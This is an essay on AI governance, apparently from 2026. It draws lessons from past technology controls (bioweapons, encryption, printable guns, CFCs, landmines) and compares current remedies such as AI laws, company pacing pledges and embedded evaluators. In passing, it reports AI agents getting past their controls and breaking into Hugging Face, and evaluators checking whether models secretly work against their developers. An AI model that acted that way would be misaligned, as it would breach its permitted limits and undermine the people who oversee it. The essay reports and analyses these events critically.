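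Wasil and colleagues point out that the convention itself detected none of this. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system because it might expose companies' secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a close parallel with military AI, where governments also fear that inspections would reveal too much.

The Soviet case also counts against the MIRI drafters' hope that somebody would reveal a large secret project, because it took about fifteen years for anyone to do so. An AI project might need far fewer people and far less time.

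### After one design is public

American law used to treat strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon appeared abroad. The federal government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

American companies could generally export only weak encryption, with 40-bit keys. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys. In 1995 a French researcher with access to a lot of idle computers tried them one after another and cracked a message in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

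Foreign companies sold stronger encryption. Lewis recalls in *H200* that they advertised their products as "ITAR-free", meaning American export controls did not apply. Online shops and banks also needed good encryption, and Daniel Bernstein was challenging the rules in court. The government took most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000.

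The export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, since many people abroad used the weak versions for years. But the controls also did lasting damage. In 2015, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing export-grade encryption, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it.

Printable guns are an even closer parallel to published weights, because the government tried to withdraw particular files. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published the plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down, and it did, but other websites already had copies. Lawyers argued for years over whether the group could repost the files, and anyone could still get them during that time.

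The harm from 3D-printed guns has been fairly limited so far, especially in the United States, where it is easier to buy a better gun than to print one. Supporters of open weights make the same marginal-risk argument about AI. But better designs followed, including the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that a designer in Germany published in 2020. People can make it without buying any regulated gun parts, so it is more useful to criminals in countries with strict gun laws.

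Governments still have some control over what people do with gun files. In 2014, a Japanese court sent a man to prison for printing guns. Printed guns also need ammunition, which many countries restrict. Large AI models are similarly limited by their need for chips, but that limit is weakening, while no gun file can remove the need for ammunition.

### After many people make and use it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that countries can withdraw a technology after it is in wide use. Manufacturers had put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam all over the world. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1985 scientists reported a large hole in it over Antarctica. The protocol at first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.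 Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol covers.

Several things made it easier to phase out CFCs. A small number of chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, could sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Violations can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

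The Montreal Protocol cut off the supply of new CFCs and let people keep their old appliances until they wore out. This approach suits chips, which eventually fail or become obsolete, much better than it suits published weights. Weights never wear out, and the people who hold them need no further supply.

Anti-personnel mines were harder to control because they are cheap and easy to make. The treaty that bans them took effect in 1999, and its members have since destroyed more than 55 million. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed over a million of its own mines.

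Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states changed their minds after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that the country now plans to buy a million new mines for about €100 million. It expects to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and have Finnish factories making the mines by 2028.

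Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, justified leaving the mine treaty by pointing to Russia, which never joined it. Nine days after the news of the purchase, he and Norway's prime minister held a meeting with leaders from 29 countries on controlling frontier AI. Zaghloul argues that the AI initiative has the same weakness as the treaty. The countries with the most advanced models might stay out, and a member that felt threatened by them would have a good reason to leave.

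Other agreements have decayed. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year. The treaty expired in February 2026. In *No Losers*, Perkovich writes that the nuclear arms control regime that helped end the Cold War "may be irreparable". He blames new technologies, contests among several powers and domestic politics that punish compromise.

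No outside authority can force a state to keep an arms control agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that states mostly rely on reciprocity, and that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology and one defection gives others a reason to follow. But even an agreement that later fails may have done some good. Finland went without anti-personnel mines for more than a decade, and the mines it destroyed can no longer injure anyone.

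### Conditions that favoured control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts to ban or regulate weapons and explained the results by desirability and feasibility. Desirability means how horrible people find a weapon compared with how useful it is to armies. Feasibility means the social and political factors that make an agreement workable. The seven cases described here suggest six more specific conditions, and the table gives a rough judgement of how well three parts of AI meet each.

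| Condition | Evidence from the cases | Published weights | Training frontier models | Running large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce physical input | Bombs need fissile material. PGP needed only a computer. | No | Yes, advanced chips | Partly, and less as models shrink |
| Visible production | CFCs show up in the air. Soviet germ laboratories stayed hidden. | No | Partly. Large sites are visible, but their work is not. | Partly. A host can see it, but private owners can hide it. |
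| Few producers | A few companies made most CFCs. Many countries can make mines. | No. Anyone can copy them. | Yes, for now | Partly. There are a few large cloud companies and many small hosts. |
| A good substitute | DuPont had other chemicals to sell. | Partly. Hosted models suit many users. | Little. Older models don't keep a company ahead. | Partly. Smaller models can do many jobs. |
| Weak demand | The US military saw little use for germ weapons. | No | No | No |
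| Shared fear of the technology | The ozone hole threatened everyone. | Little | Some, but rivals also fear each other | Some, mainly of misuse |

Published model weights, like encryption software and gun files, lack nearly every feature that makes a technology possible to contain. History gives no reason to expect that governments could withdraw the weights. Running a large model is more like using a printed gun, because controlling something other than the file can still stop some people.

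Frontier training looks much more promising on the first three conditions, the same ones that helped nuclear inspectors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) disagrees, rating AI harder to control than chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on all eight dimensions it compares, partly because it considers AI unobservable software with low barriers to entry. That describes a model anybody can download well, but it describes frontier training poorly, because frontier training now requires a data centre that costs billions of dollars and uses as much electricity as a small town.

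The same comparison is more convincing about demand. Governments wanted nuclear weapons for military reasons alone, but they want AI for economic reasons too. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2023). It adds that private companies now do most of the innovation and often resist government control.

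Inspections can deter governments from making an agreement even when they want one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies a theory by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, based on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely a country's armed forces and economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely, which reveals too many secrets when the technology is widely used. Nuclear technology has only the first problem, which helps explain why governments tolerate intrusive inspections of it. AI has both, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

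A limit on only the largest training runs would partly avoid this difficulty. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a run was military or civilian, because the rule would apply to both. They would also visit far fewer places than if they had to check every use of AI. But they would still be inspecting some of the most commercially valuable buildings in the world.

Fear is the hardest condition to judge, because it can lead people either to restrain a technology or to build it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about a new kind of bomb and German interest in uranium. The warning helped start the American bomb project, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses the letter to show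 how a warning can set off a race to build the thing it warns about. Fear of a technology favours restraint only if people fear it more than they fear a rival who has it. Ozone loss easily met this condition, because no country could gain from further damage to the ozone layer.

Seven cases can't show how much each condition matters, and a different seven might produce a different table. The conditions also tend to occur together. CFCs met nearly all of them, so nobody can say which one was decisive. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because very strong demand might outweigh everything else. The mine treaty may be an example, since it held in Finland until the army wanted mines again.

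### How far the nuclear analogy carries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained countries that didn't have the bomb. A cap on frontier AI training would have to restrain those already in the lead, who would be giving up something they were good at. Later treaties between Washington and Moscow did limit the two leading nuclear powers, but left each with enough weapons to destroy the other.

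Many countries that gave up on a nuclear bomb also had an ally's promise to defend them. The MIRI draft offers chips and AI services, which might similarly persuade smaller countries not to train their own models. Such an offer would not persuade the United States or China, because neither would be content to depend on the other's AI.

Verification is also less developed for AI, and negotiators have little experience with it outside nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than 50 years. It finds only two major agreements with such requirements in all other areas of arms control since the Second World War, and members have since abandoned one of them.

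They would also have less time. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades, but falling compute requirements could eventually make training a dangerous model cheap and easy to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, and argues that slowing or steering development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it.

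Past successes were nearly always partial, and how much that matters depends on the danger. AI Impacts points out that with most past technologies, the risk grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear power plants were about twice as worrying as one. When risk grows this way, nine nuclear states are much better than 25, and a few years' delay in the spread of an AI system that can hack power grids would be well worth having. But if a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, controls as successful as those on nuclear weapons would not be enough, although the years before they failed could still give alignment researchers more time.

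## Steps that governments, companies and individuals can take now

Partial controls on AI mostly delay the danger, which helps only if someone uses the extra time. A treaty is still years away, so readers who accept the danger may ask what they or anyone else can do now. Five questions help to separate workable remedies from good intentions: who acts, what they do, what triggers the action, how outsiders can check that it happened, and what it costs.

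An appeal for companies to put safety first identifies who should act, but not what they should do or when. Anthropic made a much more concrete promise on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, perhaps faster than people can follow. Outsiders can check whether it keeps this promise only if Anthropic lets them see what happens inside the company.

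A concrete remedy can still be far too weak. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days for each new generation of Claude. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that six more generations would take AI to a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Over six generations, that would add up to between 12 and 18 months. He had written in September that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and only the longer wait could provide about that much time. The actual delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait.

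### Laws and government action

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

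The Commission can even order a recall, but nobody could recall published weights. It is less clear how far the rules apply to a model that never goes on the market. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release.

American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report the most serious incidents. According to Lawfare, both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, although startups dispute that this frees them from the burden. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for Anthropic, which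 raised $81 billion when it went public in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Disclosure laws also depend on companies writing honest documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has its own separate safety policy. He worries that less careful companies could easily game such reports.

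Anthropic backed both laws and a similar transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315. By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

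Neither of the state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Several federal bills would cover models that companies use only internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those from internal use. They would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use.

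A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may help AI bills, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) points out that President Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strong bill would need many Republican votes.

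Governments can also enforce the laws they already have. Breaking into computers is illegal whether a person or a company's software does it, and the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the leading AI companies under its existing powers. This requires no new treaty or vote in Congress, and it could reveal internal documents that companies would not volunteer. It would be less useful against a dangerous model that had not yet harmed anyone, except where the law already covers risks before they cause harm, as EU law does.

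Most of IFP's 23 recommendations for the United States are about preparing to slow AI research rather than slowing it now. The most specific is to give CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. IFP also recommends that CAISI and industry set up a consortium to develop verification technology, including a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. It recommends that intelligence agencies watch AI development in China more closely, and that American officials use the new dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI.

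The technical work seems well worth starting now, since governments would need it to check compliance with almost any international limit. IFP thinks American officials could probably enforce limits at home with legal threats alone, but that doing so might put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

IFP's answer on triggers is less complete. CAISI would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing models. IFP leaves the thresholds for later and does not ask anyone to commit to acting on them, partly because the evidence is mixed. IFP notes that Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in capabilities by August 2026. In November, however, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from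 AI.

Thresholds can't trigger action until officials set them, and officials who wait may have to do so in a hurry. IFP fears that public alarm could lead to badly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. That seems a good reason to choose provisional thresholds soon and revise them later.

### Company pledges and pauses

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

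1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, presumably because competition law restricts such deals between rivals.
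3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the general idea, but they may not all have meant the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not affect recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

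The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for the third step, responded coolly. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay. China's suspicion was understandable, because Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

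On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside evaluator checks it again, and a board committee makes sure any problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

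Outside evaluators have since started work at both leading companies. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic had first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

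OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes these arrangements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they fall short of the access Altman promised.

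Even with better access, evaluators would still have to rely on unreliable tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who say that a model's test results reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere, and that evaluation gets harder when many AI agents work together. Evaluators can more easily check whether a company kept a specific promise. METR's researchers, for example, might be able to tell whether Anthropic had used a new model for research during the 14 days, even if they could not tell whether the model was safe.

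Companies have also delayed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and again in September, after incidents in which its agents got past their controls. Anthropic postponed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that it let the company move more people to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, though the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

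Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, expected little from any of this. *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) argues that each company wants to win and will drop its promises as soon as they become inconvenient. Karpf thinks the people who issue the warnings are mostly sincere but trust themselves too much and governments too little. After Amodei's essay came out, Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for everyone.

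Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the claim that companies will never slow down for safety. It postponed a training run in the same month it went public, when its investors would have had good reason to want speed. But a leading company can absorb a six-week delay more easily than most, and it can end the delay whenever it likes. The delay therefore shows that companies will make small sacrifices for safety, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if a pause threatened their lead.

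Anthropic's lobbying supports Karpf's view. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement that would leave states free to set stricter rules. Bullock suggests turning that proposal into a bill and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it, which would be a fair test and take little effort.

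Other critics doubt that even the proposed law would be enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time could give risky work official endorsement. Their objection also applies to IFP's thresholds, and it supports setting limits well below the level where danger seems likely, though that would make them more expensive.

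### What individuals can do

People who work for AI companies have the most direct influence. On 28 July more than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

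The statement was vague, but others made it more concrete. IFP wrote its report largely to work out what the request might mean in practice, and Amodei used the same phrase for his September plan. Neither was a government decision, and Trump rejected a slowdown less than two months later. The signatories did show that support for slowing down extended across rival companies, which one company's statement could not have shown.

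Resignations may have had a faster effect. Amodei published his first essay days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the essay came after researchers had left the company and voiced concerns about existential threats. But Amodei said he wrote it because of the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build AI. He had also signed the employees' statement in July, so he might well have written the essay anyway. When an employee resigns, the company also loses one of the people most likely to object to its next decision.

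Employees who stay can, as IFP suggests, ask their employers to publish how much AI research their models do, how often people check it, and how much better the internal models are than the public ones. They can also report dangers to the authorities. SB 53 protects some employees who reasonably believe that their company's work creates a catastrophic danger. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen such protections.

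Employees still take a risk when they speak to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators a month later, but it had said during the dispute that it was already finalising them, so there is no good reason to credit the dismissed employees. A company that wants outside evaluators to find problems should probably tell employees in writing what they may discuss with those evaluators.

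People outside the industry can write to their legislators, ideally about a particular bill. Those who mainly want to know about accidents could ask their members of Congress to support the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, and those who want development to stop could ask them to support the Sanders–Casar bill. It is hard to trace a vote to any one letter, but a legislator can at least accept or refuse a specific request.

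Some people have also given money to political candidates. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress and raised $1.2 million on the first day. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) suggests that donors worried about AI safety may have been part of the reason. Industry groups were preparing to spend against candidates like him, and these donations might have partly offset that spending.

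Karpf prefers local opposition to data centres, because he trusts neither the companies nor the Trump administration to make good rules. This remedy is fairly concrete, since residents can object when a company applies to build and everyone can see whether the building goes up. But fewer data centres would also mean less computing power for medicine and for finding software flaws, and a company that loses one site may build at another. IFP would instead make data centres easier to build, because it thinks a larger American lead would leave more time to manage the risks.

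Safety and defensive work has the clearest results. Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the July attack days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. METR then investigated how the agents had behaved, and Amodei cited its findings when he explained why he had come to favour a slower pace. This is about the closest the public evidence comes to showing that outside research changed a company's position. People with suitable skills can do similar work or help repair open-source software, and others can help pay the volunteers who maintain it.

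### Six remedies compared

The table below applies the five questions to six remedies. A good score does not mean anyone will adopt the remedy. The MIRI draft is one of the most precise, yet the two governments it relies on have agreed only to talk. Amodei's first step and early access for defenders are further along because a company could start them without anyone's permission. The state laws fall in between, since they bind companies but mostly require them to describe and report what they do.

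| Remedy | Who acts and what they do | Trigger | How outsiders can check | Main cost | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's ten steps | Governments, companies and the public do ten very different things | None for most steps | Easy for audits, very hard for a change of culture | Small for audits, very large for an "Apollo program" | Embedded evaluators resemble his second step |
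| The MIRI draft | The United States and China lead a coalition that limits training and tracks chips | Training runs and groups of chips above fixed sizes | Inspections, chip records and whistleblowers | Lost benefits from AI and losses to industry | No such limit is in force |
| *AI 2040*: Plan A | The same two governments slow development and delay superintelligence until 2040 | In the scenario, superintelligence is close | Monitoring of declared projects | Ten years' delay in the benefits of superintelligence | Still a proposal |
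| Amodei's steps | Companies admit evaluators, then companies and governments coordinate | The end of training for the 14-day wait, nothing definite for coordination | Evaluators inside the companies | Slower research and some loss of secrecy | METR is inside Anthropic, OpenAI has begun a pilot, and the wider coordination is still a proposal |
| State transparency laws, including Illinois SB 315 | Large developers disclose how they manage serious risks | In California and New York, developing a frontier model with revenue above $500 million | Published frameworks and reports to officials | Staff time and possible fines | California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect in January |
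| Early access for defenders | A developer lets defenders use a model before its general release | The developer judges the model too dangerous to release widely | Public counts of reported and repaired flaws | Delayed sales and more work for maintainers | Under way since April, but repairs to open-source software lag far behind the reports |
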